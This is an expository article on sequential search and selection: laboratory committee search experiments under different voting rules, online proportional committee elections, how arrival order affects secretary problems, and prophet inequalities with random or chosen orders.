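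A member earned 30 points minus the final rank of the chosen option, so she gained 29 points for her favourite and lost 10 for her least favourite. The experimenters paid 20 cents a point for five randomly chosen games, plus $5 for taking part. Improving the rank by one place in every game was therefore worth a dollar.

In one experiment the members' rankings were unrelated, and in another they were identical. The equilibrium thresholds that the experimenters calculated imply these averages:

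| Rankings | Yes votes needed | At option 10, a member votes for | Options seen | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | Her best five so far | 2.2 | 19.4 |
| Unrelated | 2 | Her best three so far | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| Unrelated | 3 | Her best three so far | 27 | 10.9 |
| Identical | Any | Nothing | 22 | 3.3 |

If one vote is enough to choose an option and members' tastes are unrelated, each member should vote for the second option if she prefers it to the first, because a colleague will probably choose for her if she waits. The committee then stops at the second option seven times out of eight, and the result is hardly better than the 20.5 that members would expect from a random choice.

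Real committees of this kind didn't stop so quickly. The next table compares the length of each search with the length equilibrium play would have produced in the same game, and gives the average number of games out of 30.

| Rankings | Yes votes needed | Too short | As predicted | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 21.7 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 17.4 |
| Unrelated | 3 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
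| Identical | 1 | 24.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Identical | 2 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 1.7 |
| Identical | 3 | 6.1 | 13.6 | 10.3 |

Committees with unrelated rankings searched too long when one or two votes were enough to end the search. Under the same two rules, committees with identical rankings stopped too early.

Ordinary mistakes could explain part of this contrast. When the search is predicted to end almost immediately, mistakes can do little except lengthen it. When members have identical rankings, they should refuse the first eleven options. If one vote is enough to stop, any of the three can end the search too early, whereas a unanimity rule prevents one impatient member from doing so.

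Still, some members with unrelated rankings seem not to have understood how weak their position was. Their colleagues were more demanding than the theory predicted, which gave each member some reason to be more demanding too. But *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* reports that the best reply to colleagues' actual behavior at the second option was the same as in equilibrium, which was to vote yes if that option beat the first.

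A longer search can be better for the committee as a whole. Suppose one yes vote is enough to stop the search and two members always vote no, leaving the third to search alone. The third member can expect a rank of 3.3 and the others 20.5. The average of 14.8 is much better than the equilibrium average of 19.4, although the two who always vote no do slightly worse than in equilibrium.

Unanimity gave members the best results in both committee experiments. The theory predicts this when members' rankings are unrelated, but it predicts that the voting rule will make no difference when their rankings are identical. Unanimity's advantage in the second case must therefore come from how people actually vote.

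The experimenters also had people search alone for 50 games. On average, each person stopped too soon in 19.4 games and too late in 8.9. Only committees that had to be unanimous made more strategic decisions than the lone searchers, and their results weren't significantly better. The comparison isn't quite fair to the committees, because a lone searcher earned a dollar for each rank in a paid game and a committee member only 20 cents.

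### Two people with different tastes

Pairs also tend to search too long. In *Sequential search by groups with rank-dependent payoffs*, Mak, Rapoport and Seale (2014) gave the two members of each pair different preferences over the same options and showed them only relative ranks. The pairs searched longer than they would have in equilibrium, and the experimenters advised managers to look for compromises early.

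Two things that should have made no difference affected the players' decisions. One was the rank of the previous option, which the pair had already refused and couldn't go back to. An option may look better or worse depending on the one just before it. The other was how the partner ranked the current option. Players may have wanted to be fair to their partners or hoped for a favour in return, but the result doesn't show which.

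### Are committee members less demanding?

The standard theory of committee search predicts that members accept options they would refuse if they were searching alone. Hizen, Kawata and Sasaki (2012), in *An Experimental Test of a Committee Search Model*, tested this with 60 students at Hokkaido University. In each round, a student saw a value between 0 and 3,000, with every value equally likely. If the search went on, it had a 5% chance of being forced to end, in which case the student received the value just refused. Students played alone and in groups of three, and the experimenters paid them one yen per point for one of their eight games.

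Solving the equations in the paper gives the predictions in this table. In the committee games shown here, each member saw a different value.

| Who decides | Predicted threshold | Predicted rounds | Average rounds observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2,450 | 4.5 | 3.2 in the first game, 4.6 in the last |
| Committee, one vote needed | 1,620 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Committee, two votes needed | 1,970 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
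| Committee, three votes needed | 1,940 | 10.9 | 11.7 |

The observed search lengths are very close to the predictions, except in the first solo game, where students stopped too soon. The committee averages are less precise than they look, though, because each comes from only 20 searches. Three students shared each search, and each student played each committee game once.

The length of a search doesn't reveal the members' thresholds, so Hizen and colleagues also analysed individual votes. For a given value, students were 12 to 16 percentage points more likely to vote to stop in these committees than in their first solo game. Differences in patience or attitudes to risk could have caused some of this increase, so the experimenters subtracted the effect they found in committees whose members all saw the same value. This left an increase of about seven points when one vote was enough to stop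 and six when two were needed, but almost none under unanimity.

The lack of an effect under unanimity counts against the theory, which predicts nearly the same threshold whether two votes or three are required. But the subtraction may remove too much, because even when everyone sees the same value, a patient colleague can block an option under unanimity, which gives the others a reason to accept less.

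In *Committee Search with Ex-ante Heterogeneous Agents* (2017), Inukai, Kawata and Sasaki looked for the cause in an experiment with 135 students. All three members of a committee saw the same value, but each also had a known bonus of −500, 500 or 1,500 points, which they received only if the committee accepted an option. A member with a large bonus should accept lower values because she has more to lose if the search is forced to end before the committee accepts an option.

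This identifies the pivotal voter, who is the member with the middle bonus if two votes are needed. Whenever she wants to accept, so does the member with the largest bonus, and whenever she wants to refuse, so does the member with the smallest. She therefore controls the result and should vote as she would alone. Yet after a similar correction for other differences between students, Inukai and colleagues found that pivotal voters also became less demanding under all three voting rules.

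Fear of being outvoted can't explain this, because colleagues who vote as the theory predicts can't outvote the pivotal voter. She may not have realized that she was in control, or may have wanted to help colleagues who were more eager to stop. Either of these could also have affected the students in Hokkaido, so their lower standards only partly support the standard theory.

### From the laboratory to real committees

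Experimenters can assign preferences to people at random and then change only the voting rule. Researchers studying a real hiring committee would struggle to separate the effect of the rule from the reasons for adopting it, or to find out how each member ranked the applicants. The experiments are therefore good evidence that requiring more votes lengthens a search, and that people don't fully adjust their standards to the rule.

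These experiments are much weaker evidence of how well real committees choose. The participants voted without discussion, whereas a real committee can argue, trade favours and agree on a standard before the first interview. Participants also learned the result of each game immediately and could try again, while a firm may take years to find out whether it hired well and may never learn how good the rejected candidates were. Higher stakes might make committees more careful, but could also make members less willing to compromise.

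The results for three people also don't justify requiring unanimity in larger groups. *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* calculates the best rule for committees of different sizes, again with 40 options and members who play equilibrium strategies.

| Members | Votes to require if rankings are unrelated | Votes to require if their correlation is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
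| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 57 | 85 |

When members' rankings are unrelated, requiring unanimity is already too strict for a group of four. With 100 members, even the best rule gives an expected rank of 19.0, barely better than choosing an option at random. If the correlation between rankings is 2/3, the expected rank is 7.5.

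## An electorate filling several seats one candidate at a time

When a committee fills only one post, all its members must accept the same person. With several posts, different groups can each get someone they want, so it makes sense to ask whether each group gets its fair share.

Suppose m candidates for k seats appear one at a time, and every voter scores each candidate on arrival. A rule fixed in advance then makes a final decision to elect or reject the candidate, using only the scores given so far. A voter's benefit from the finished committee is the sum of her scores for its members. If only the voters' total benefit mattered, we could add up their scores for each candidate and treat the electorate as one employer hiring k people.

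*Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) uses the example of a mathematics department hiring two people. Half of the hiring board are theoreticians and half are applied mathematicians, and each group gives points only to candidates from its own field.

| Candidate, in order of arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each theoretician | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
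| Score from each applied mathematician | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Electing candidates 4 and 6 gives the highest total, with 6 points for each applied mathematician, but leaves the theoreticians, who are half the board, with nobody they want. Electing candidates 3 and 4 would give each applied mathematician 3 points and each theoretician 2, and would lower the total by only a sixth.

### Extended justified representation

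If there are k seats, a group that makes up 1/k of the electorate and agrees on a candidate can reasonably claim one seat. A group twice as large that agrees on two candidates can claim two, and so on. Aziz, Brill and colleagues turned this idea into a standard called extended justified representation, or EJR, in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014). It applies to ballots on which voters either approve or don't approve each candidate.

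Let n be the number of voters. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, EJR requires that each group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates include at least one voter who approves ℓ or more of the people elected.

Requiring this for every member, rather than only one, can be impossible. Suppose six voters fill two seats, and they approve {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively. Each candidate has three supporters, which is enough to claim a seat, so satisfying every supporter would require electing all three candidates.

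The requirement also applies to subgroups within a group, which makes it stronger. Suppose there are five seats and 40 out of 100 voters approve the same two candidates. At least one of the 40 must approve at least two of the people elected. At least 21 of the 40 must approve at least one, because any 20 who approved none of the winners would themselves be entitled to a representative.

*Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) extends EJR to graded ballots, on which voters score the candidates. The extension applies to any set T of candidates and any group of voters whose share of the electorate is at least |T|/k, where |T| is the number of candidates in T. At least one member of the group must give the elected candidates a total score no lower than a threshold, which is calculated by taking the lowest score that any member gives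 each candidate in T and adding these scores up.

On the hiring board, each group is half the electorate and can claim one of the two seats. The theoreticians all give candidate 3 two points, so at least one theoretician must get two points from the committee. Candidate 2 alone isn't enough for that. The applied mathematicians can claim three points. Only candidates 3 and 4, or candidates 3 and 6, meet both claims.

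Peters and colleagues proved that some committee always meets the standard, whatever the scores. Finding it may require seeing all the candidates first.

### Yes-or-no ballots

*Online Approval Committee Elections* (Do, Hervouin and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with yes-or-no ballots, no rule that decides on candidates as they arrive can always satisfy extended justified representation (EJR). Suppose there are two voters and two seats, and only the first voter approves the first candidate, while only the second voter approves the second. The rule has to elect both candidates, because each voter is half the electorate and may not approve anyone who arrives later. Two more candidates then arrive, and both voters approve both of them. The two voters together are now entitled to two seats, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve two of the people elected. But both seats are already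 filled, and each voter approves only one of the people elected.

Proportional justified representation is a weaker standard. If a group can claim ℓ seats, its members must together approve at least ℓ of the people elected, but no single member has to approve all ℓ. The two voters in the example meet this standard because they approve two elected people between them.

Do and colleagues showed that a simple rule called greedy budgeting always meets this weaker standard:

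1. Give each voter k/n dollars, and let each seat cost one dollar.
2. When a candidate arrives, elect that person if the supporters have a dollar left between them. They share the cost.
3. If seats would otherwise stay empty, fill them with the last candidates to arrive.

A group that can claim ℓ seats starts with at least ℓ dollars. It has at least one dollar left until the rule has elected ℓ candidates who are each approved by at least one member of the group, so until then it can afford any candidate whom all its members approve.

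Do and colleagues' second rule approximates EJR itself. It meets EJR for every group that is H(k) times the usual size, where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The rule elects a candidate if, for some ℓ, at least H(k) × ℓn/k of the candidate's supporters each approve fewer than ℓ of the people already elected.

The rule never elects more than k candidates. Suppose these supporters split the one-dollar cost of the seat equally, so that each pays at most k/(nℓH(k)). A voter who already approves j elected people can be among them only if ℓ is at least j + 1. Her successive payments are therefore at most k/(nH(k)) times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they add up to at most k/n. The n voters together pay at most k dollars, which buys at most k seats.

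Do and colleagues also proved that no online rule can do noticeably better when k is large. The loss is considerable on a small committee, although Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin call it modest and H(k) grows slowly, reaching only 5.2 for 100 seats. With ten seats, a group needs 29% of the electorate instead of 10% to be sure of one seat, and even a unanimous electorate can be sure only that some voter approves three of the ten people elected. Unlike greedy budgeting, the second rule can also leave a group with nobody even though its members agree on a candidate and make up 1/k of the electorate.

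### Graded ballots

Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin proved that with graded ballots, no online rule can guarantee each group a fixed share of its claim, however small that share is. Every online rule fails on some sequence of candidates, even though graded ballots give it more information.

Suppose five voters are filling five seats from ten candidates, and we want some member of each group to get at least a tenth of what the group can claim.

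- The first candidate gets 1 point from the first voter and 0 from everyone else. This voter is a fifth of the electorate, so she can claim a seat. If the rule refuses the candidate and she likes nobody who comes later, she ends up with 0, which is less than a tenth of 1. The rule has to elect the candidate.
- The second candidate gets 1 point from the second voter only, the third from the third voter only, and so on. The rule has to elect all five, and the seats are full.
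- Five more candidates arrive, and every voter gives each of them 3 points. The whole electorate can now claim 15 points, so some voter should have at least 1.5. Each of them has 1.

If the late candidates score 300 instead of 3, the same sequence rules out even a guaranteed share of 1/1000. In general, a guaranteed share of 1/β fails once the late candidates score more than β/k. On yes-or-no ballots, a late candidate can't be worth more to a voter than an early one she approves, so the loss in this sequence can't exceed a factor of k.

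The proof fixes the share first and then chooses the range of scores. If voters must use whole numbers from 0 to 5, a finite guarantee does exist. Greedy budgeting, counting any positive score as support, gives at least 1 point to some member of every group with a claim, and no group can claim more than 5k points when there are k seats. With five seats, the guarantee is therefore at least 1/25, which is too small to be much use. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin suggest that tightly restricting the scores might avoid such strongly negative results.

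Counting only larger groups, as Do and colleagues did, doesn't help with graded ballots either. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin state this too, but their printed proof covers only groups of the usual size. A simpler sequence proves the full claim. Suppose there are five seats and every voter scores the candidates 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, in order of arrival. Even if the whole electorate can claim only one seat, the elected candidates' scores should add up to at least the highest score that has appeared so far. Each score is higher than all the earlier ones put together, so the rule has to elect every candidate who arrives, and it has no seat left for the one who scores 32.

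### Random order and forecasts

These proofs assume a worst-case order, in which an opponent arranges the candidates to exploit the rule and might send nobody good after any refusal. If the ten candidates in the first sequence came in random order, the five weak ones would all come first with probability 1/252. The six candidates in the second sequence would come in order from worst to best with probability 1/720.

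Under random order, a rule can reject an initial batch of candidates and use it as a sample, just as a single employer does. Bad orders are still possible, so a rule that does this can guarantee fairness only with some probability or on average.

Forecasts could also help, even if they don't describe each candidate. *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022) presents a rule that divides a budget among shared projects as they appear, using an initial estimate of each person's total value for all of them. In the sequence with five voters, each voter's scores add up to 16. Knowing this at the start would be a good reason not to give a seat to a candidate worth 1 point to one voter. If the forecast instead gives the probability that each voter will approve the next candidate, it is sometimes possible to plan by backward induction. Do and colleagues show how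 to do this when the goal is to maximize the number of voters who approve of at least one elected candidate.

### Online equal shares

For random order, Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin adapted the method of equal shares, a voting rule for elections in which all the candidates are known. As in greedy budgeting, voters get equal amounts of money and each seat costs a dollar, but a candidate's supporters pay in proportion to the scores they gave, or everything they have left if that is less. The rule repeatedly elects the candidate who costs supporters the least per point, until no remaining candidate's supporters can afford the seat. Peters and colleagues proved that the result meets EJR for graded ballots, except that a group may fall short by the value of one candidate.

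The online version works like this:

1. Refuse the first 1/e of the candidates, and use equal shares to choose a reference committee from them.
2. When a new candidate arrives, apply equal shares to the reference committee plus the newcomer. If the newcomer doesn't win a place, refuse them.
3. If the newcomer does win a place, put them in the reference committee instead of the person they displace. Elect them only if the person they displace came from the first batch.
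4. Fill any seats left at the end with the last candidates.

The condition in step 3 ensures that the rule never elects more than k people, because at most k members of the reference committee come from the first batch.

With the hiring board's six candidates, the rule rejects the first two and makes them the reference committee. Candidate 3 displaces candidate 2, and candidate 4 displaces candidate 1, so the rule elects candidates 3 and 4. The elected committee satisfies extended justified representation (EJR).

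The proved guarantee is weak and covers only elections in which each voter gives a positive score to at most one candidate. In these elections, each person whom ordinary equal shares would elect has at least a 1/e chance of winning a seat. The chance of electing all k of them is about (1/e)^k for a large field, or 13.5% for two seats and 0.7% for five. This chance doesn't shrink further as the number of candidates grows, whereas it would if the rule picked k people at random.

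The same steps work with voting rules other than equal shares. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin also tried a variant called bounded overspending, which lets voters exceed their budgets by a limited amount. The council of Pruszków in Poland has adopted ordinary equal shares for one of its budget votes.

### The online Nash rule

Another way to be fair is to give more weight to voters whose total scores are low so far. If u is the total score a voter gives to the members of the elected committee, the committee's Nash welfare is the sum of log(1 + u) over all voters. A voter's first points add the most to this sum. With natural logarithms, a candidate whom a voter scores at 3 adds 1.39 if her total is 0, but only 0.69 if it is already 2.

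The online Nash rule elects one person from each of k segments:

1. Cut the sequence of candidates into k segments of equal length.
2. In each segment, refuse the first 1/e of the candidates, but note how much each would add to the Nash welfare of the people already elected.
3. Elect the next candidate in that segment who would add at least as much as the best of those refused.
4. If no such candidate comes, elect the last one in the segment.

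For the hiring board, each segment has three candidates, and the rule rejects the first. In the first segment, candidate 1 would have added 1.10 for each applied mathematician, which sets the standard. The rule rejects candidate 2, who would add only 0.69 for each theoretician, and elects candidate 3, who would add 1.10 for each theoretician and so equals the standard. In the second segment, candidate 4 sets the standard, candidate 5 falls short and candidate 6 equals it. The rule therefore elects candidates 3 and 6, a result that also meets EJR.

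When candidates arrive in random order, the rule's average Nash welfare is at least about 1/11 of the highest possible. Fujii (2019) notes in *An improved algorithm for the submodular secretary problem with a cardinality constraint* that a later analysis of the same method raises this bound to 0.17. Fujii's proof for a related method shows where 0.17 comes from.

- The members of the best committee fall into the k segments at random. A given segment contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is always at least 63%. If we keep one from each segment that has any, we keep at least 63% of the best committee's Nash welfare on average, because of diminishing returns.
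- In each segment, the rule finds the best available addition with probability about 1/e. On average, it therefore gains at least 1/e of what the member we kept from that segment would add.
- Let V be the average Nash welfare of the members we kept, and N that of the people the rule elects. Adding the kept members to the elected committee would raise its welfare by at least V − N. So N is at least (V − N)/e, which means that N is at least V/(1 + e). Since V is at least 63% of the maximum, N is at least 17% of it.

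Other rules can guarantee much more. *The Submodular Secretary Problem* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) considers all goals that, like Nash welfare, never fall when someone joins the committee and have diminishing returns. It proves that the best possible guarantee for such goals is at least 1/e (about 37%) for every k and approaches 63% as k grows. For large k, its rule uses a threshold instead of segments. The rule elects a candidate who would add more to the goal than the current threshold, which rises with each election and falls over time.

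A share of the maximum Nash welfare is hard to interpret, though, because Nash welfare here is a sum of logarithms. If every voter could have had 20 points, a committee that gives each of them only 0.7 points still reaches 17% of the maximum. The guarantee also applies to the electorate as a whole, so it doesn't protect any particular group.

### Tests on real ballots

Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin tested four rules on 773 real elections with yes-or-no ballots. The elections came from Pabulib, a library of data on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. The researchers treated each project as a candidate and ignored its cost. For each of five committee sizes, they ran every election with the projects in five random orders.

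The measure of fairness was EJR+, a stricter version of EJR. A committee violates EJR+ if some refused candidate has at least ℓn/k supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ of the people elected. These supporters don't have to agree on any other candidate. The table shows the averages for the smallest and largest committees.

| Rule | Underrepresented voters, seats for 1/20 of candidates | Underrepresented voters, seats for 1/4 | Shortfall in candidates, seats for 1/20 | Shortfall in candidates, seats for 1/4 | Seconds per vote |
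|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy budgeting | 2.06% | 1.41% | 0.29 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Online equal shares | 2.03% | 1.42% | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Online bounded overspending | 2.03% | 1.40% | 0.28 | 1.00 | 6.8 |
| Online Nash rule | 2.01% | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.3 |

All four rules left about 2% of voters or fewer underrepresented. That is much better than the worst-case proofs might suggest, but the proofs about graded ballots don't apply to this data. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin give no comparable figure for a rule that ignores fairness, so it isn't clear how much of the result is due to the rules. They couldn't use EJR+ on graded ballots because nobody had defined it for such ballots until Skowron (2026) did so in October, in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*.

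For graded ballots, the experimenters used 5,000 people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and 1,000 people's ratings of 1,700 films, both on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared the rules on average satisfaction, the share of voters who got nothing, the satisfaction of the worst-off quarter, and inequality. Depending on the measure, online bounded overspending was among the best two rules in 81% to 94% of the sushi comparisons and 90% to 97% of the film comparisons. Greedy budgeting came first most often for sushi, but much less often for films, where an initial sample is more useful because there are so many candidates.

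The online Nash rule came last in more than 90% of the comparisons on every measure. One likely reason is that it must elect exactly one candidate from each segment, even if one segment has several excellent candidates and another has none. The rule with the most consistent results, online bounded overspending, has no proven guarantee of its own.

The ranking changed again in 300 artificial elections with two opposed groups, one of which approved every candidate in its half of the field. The Nash rule gave this group less than its proportional share in 2.7% of cases, compared with 19.7% for online equal shares and 27% for bounded overspending. But the Nash rule had the largest average deficit, at 3.9 seats, compared with 1.9 and 0.9 respectively. Greedy budgeting never fell short, because a group this united always has enough budget for its share of the seats.

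## Choosing the order for a single decision maker

Random order helps a chooser who knows nothing about the options, because it makes the early ones a fair sample of the rest. If somebody sets the order on purpose, the chooser's chances of choosing well depend on what that person knows and wants.

### When the chooser sees only ranks

Suppose a hostile planner knows how all n applicants rank and arranges the interviews to make the employer fail. He can hold her chance of hiring the best applicant to 1/n, whatever rule she uses. He picks a number i from 1 to n at random, puts the best applicant at interview i, and fills the earlier interviews with other applicants in order from worse to better. Each applicant through interview i is then the best so far, so the employer learns nothing about i. She can only guess i, and she is right with probability 1/n. With 100 applicants, her chance falls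 from 37% to 1%.

Seeing the applicants' scores may not help the chooser. *A Stochastic Game of Optimal Stopping and Order Selection* (Gnedin and Krengel, 1995) studies a game in which a planner sees n random numbers and decides in what order to show them to the chooser. Both players know the numbers' distribution. With two numbers, the planner can first show the one whose percentile is closer to 50. The other number is farther from the median and equally likely to be above or below it, so the chooser finds the larger number only half the time, compared with three times out of four in random order.

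A helpful planner who knows the ranking can guarantee that the employer hires the best applicant. If they agree that the best will come first, she hires the first applicant. If he knows her rule, they don't need an agreement. For example, if she plans to refuse the first 37 of 100 applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before, he can put the second best among the first 37 and the best later.

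A planner who favours one applicant can exploit the same rule. For example, a recruitment agency can send 37 weaker applicants first and its favourite next. This works for any applicant in the top 63.

If the employer sets the order herself but can't tell the applicants apart before she meets them, she gains nothing over random order. Whatever she has seen so far, the remaining applicants all look the same to her, so it makes no difference whom she calls next. But if a hostile planner would otherwise set the order, she can raise her chance of hiring the best applicant from 1/n to at least 1/e by shuffling the list.

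### How much randomness the order needs

Choosing an order at random from all n! possibilities takes about 18.5 million coin tosses for a million applicants. Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh (2015) showed in *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* that the employer's chance of success still approaches 1/e with far fewer tosses, because the planner can draw the order from a fixed list whose length grows only in proportion to log n.

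A simpler rule shows why a short list works. Suppose the employer refuses the first half of the applicants and hires the next record. She succeeds whenever the second best applicant is in the first half and the best is in the second, which happens with probability just over 1/4 in a random order. This condition involves only two applicants, so the list only has to work for every pair, not for each of the n! possible rankings. For a million applicants, some list of 4,096 orders meets the condition for every pair in at least a fifth of its orders. The employer can pick an order from this list with twelve coin tosses and have at least a 20% chance of success, even if an opponent who has seen the list, but not the tosses, decides how the applicants rank.

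Real arrival orders are often only partly random, and Kesselheim and colleagues looked for conditions under which the classical rule still works. One condition is that any k applicants are about equally likely to arrive in each of their k! possible orders. If this holds for k = 3, some rule has a chance of success that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of applicants grows. As k grows and the orders become closer to equally likely, the chance approaches 1/e.

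The condition is too weak for k = 2. Suppose a coin toss decides between alphabetical order and its reverse, so any two applicants are equally likely to come in either order. An opponent can choose the best applicant at random and make the others worse the further they are from that person in alphabetical order. Whichever end the employer starts from, each applicant up to and including the best is better than everyone before, so her chance of choosing the best is again 1/n.

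For a similar reason, no fixed number of orders is enough for every n. In a large enough field, any k orders contain a large group of applicants who always appear in the same sequence or its reverse, and the opponent can put the best applicant in that group. Kesselheim and colleagues state more strongly that the number of orders needed grows in proportion to log n. But their printed proof leaves out the fact that the employer sees whether an applicant is a record before deciding, so it doesn't establish this limit.

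They also constructed an unusual set of orders for which a good rule exists but is far too complicated to compute in practice. They took this as evidence that no simple test can identify all the orders that allow a good rule.

### Setting the order for several choices

An employer hiring several people can learn from some applicants and then choose the order in which to see the rest. Jaillet, Soto and Zenklusen (2012), in *Advances on Matroid Secretary Problems*, used this freedom to guarantee a quarter of the best total for every matroid, 14 years before Singla proved the same guarantee for random order. *Free-Order Online Selection for k-Systems* (2025) gives a version of their rule and extends it to items that must satisfy several matroid constraints at once.

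For the company that wants a network without loops, the rule works like this:

1. Toss a coin for each link. Inspect and refuse all the links that land heads, and rank this sample from most to least valuable.
2. Go down the ranking one sampled link at a time. After each, call in any remaining links whose two towns the sampled links considered so far have just connected. Accept a link if it is worth more than the current sampled link and forms no loop with those already accepted.
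3. At the end, call in the links whose towns the sample never connects, and accept any that form no loop.

The quarter comes from multiplying two probabilities. A link in the best network, between towns U and V, stays out of the sample with probability 1/2. If we go through the other links from most valuable to least, the sampled and unsampled links are equally likely to be first to connect U and V by another route, so the unsampled links fail to be first with probability at least 1/2.

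In that case, the company can accept the link between U and V when it calls that link in. If the sample has just completed a route, every link accepted so far is unsampled and worth more than the last sampled link on that route. The unsampled links worth that much don't yet connect U and V, so the accepted links don't either. The link between U and V also passes the test in step 2, because links worth more than a member of the best network never connect the two towns that member joins. If neither group completes a route, the company can accept the link in step 3. The overall chance is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

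Huang's rule guarantees 1/e when the order is random, so a company that can set the order now does better by shuffling the links and using that rule.

### The prophet inequality

Choosing the order becomes more useful when the chooser knows something about each option in advance. Suppose she faces n boxes containing independent prizes, and knows the distribution of each prize but not its value. She opens one box at a time and must either take the prize and stop, or refuse it for good. Her payoff is the value of the prize she takes.

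The usual benchmark is a prophet, who sees all the prizes in advance and takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees the chooser an expected prize of at least a fixed fraction of the prophet's, whatever the distributions are.

Two boxes are enough to show how much the order matters. The safe box always contains 1. The risky box contains 1/ε with a small probability ε and is otherwise empty. Each box is worth 1 on average.

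The prophet takes the risky prize if there is one and otherwise takes the safe prize, so he expects ε × (1/ε) + (1 − ε) × 1 = 2 − ε. If the chooser opens the safe box first, she expects 1 whether she takes the safe prize or refuses it and opens the risky box. If she opens the risky box first, she can take the risky prize if there is one and otherwise take the safe prize, so she does as well as the prophet. The table gives the results for ε = 0.01.

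| Order | The chooser expects | Share of the prophet's result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe box first | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Random | 1.495 | 75.1% |
| Risky box first | 1.99 | 100% |

An employer might be choosing between a colleague whose work she knows well and an outsider who is probably unsuitable but could be outstanding. If she must accept or reject each candidate right after the interview, she should interview the outsider first.

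### A guarantee for any order

Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston showed in the 1970s that the chooser can always expect to get at least half as much as the prophet. The example with two boxes shows that no rule can guarantee more if a hostile planner sets the order.

One rule that achieves this needs very little information. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, point out that the chooser needs to know only μ, the expected value of the largest prize. She takes the first prize worth at least μ/2. Let p be the chance that at least one prize is that large. Her payoff has two parts:

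- She gets the first μ/2 of value whenever she takes a prize, which is worth p × μ/2 on average.
- She also gets any excess over μ/2. For each box, the chance that no other box contains a prize large enough to stop her is at least 1 − p. The largest prize exceeds μ/2 by at least μ/2 on average, so the excesses of all the boxes add up to at least this much. She therefore gets at least (1 − p) × μ/2 from them.

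The sum is at least μ/2. The argument doesn't use the order, so it holds even if the planner can see the prizes.

### Random and chosen orders

The chooser can get a larger share if the order is random, and a slightly larger share still if she chooses the order. The table gives the best guarantees as of late 2026.

| Who sets the order | Share the chooser can guarantee | No rule can guarantee more than |
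|---|---|---|
| A hostile planner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance | 0.7005 | 0.7235 |
| The chooser | 0.74500001 | 0.74544 |

Esfandiari and colleagues (2015) showed in *Prophet Secretary* that the two-box example rules out any guarantee above 3/4 in random order. Bubna and Chiplunkar (2022), in *Prophet Inequality*, lowered the limit to 0.7254 using one safe box and many identical risky boxes, each with several possible prizes. Their limit applies even if the chooser learns the random order before she starts. Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona (2023), in *Prophet Inequalities*, lowered the limit to 0.7235 for a chooser who learns the order only as she opens the boxes.

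The best guarantee for random order was 0.688 in 2025. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues raised it to 0.6902 with a rule that uses only μ. Each box arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and the chooser takes the first prize above a threshold that falls steadily to zero.

This rule does badly when many boxes contain the same modest prize. Suppose the threshold falls to 0.46μ at time 0.4. A thousand boxes each contain a prize worth slightly more than 0.46μ, and one other box has a tiny chance of containing an enormous prize. The chooser will almost certainly take a modest prize by about time 0.4, so she probably won't open the other box.

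In November, *Breaking 0.70 in Prophet Secretary Using Only the Mean* (Li, 2026) addressed this problem and raised the guarantee to 0.7005. Until time 0.84, the chooser takes a prize only if it is both above the threshold and a record, with ties broken at random. The best modest prize to arrive by time 0.8 is equally likely to have come at any moment before then. About half the time, it came before time 0.4, when the threshold was still too high for the chooser to take it, and no modest prize that arrives between then and time 0.8 can be a record. The chooser is therefore still searching at time 0.8 about half the time. After time 0.84, she drops the record condition, which makes her less likely to end up with nothing.

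If the chooser sets the order, the limit of 0.74544 comes from the hardest known case, in which all the boxes have the same distribution. Changing the order of such boxes doesn't help, and Robert Kertz showed in 1986 that no rule can guarantee a larger share for them.

### How the chosen order works

In October 2026, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D*, came within 0.00045 of this limit. Their rule has three steps:

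1. Draw a random arrival time for each box, independently of the others. The distribution of the time depends on the box, and some boxes may not arrive at all.
2. Open the boxes in order of arrival.
3. Take the first prize that reaches the threshold for that box at that time.

The order is still random, but the chooser can make some boxes more likely than others to come early. Earlier rules of this kind reached 0.7251 and 0.7258. Bubna and Chiplunkar, who found the rule that reached 0.7258, were the first to show that choosing the order guarantees more than random order can.

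Peng and Tang design the times and thresholds so that the chooser takes each prize with a probability that is a fixed multiple, Γ, of its chance of being the largest. With the two boxes and ε = 0.01, the safe prize is the largest with probability 0.99, and the risky prize is always the largest if it exists. For Γ = 0.745, the chooser should therefore take the safe prize with probability 0.738, and the risky prize, if there is one, with probability 0.745. She then expects 0.738 + 0.745 = 1.483, which is 0.745 times what the prophet expects. She could do better with these boxes, but the aim is a rule that works for every set of boxes.

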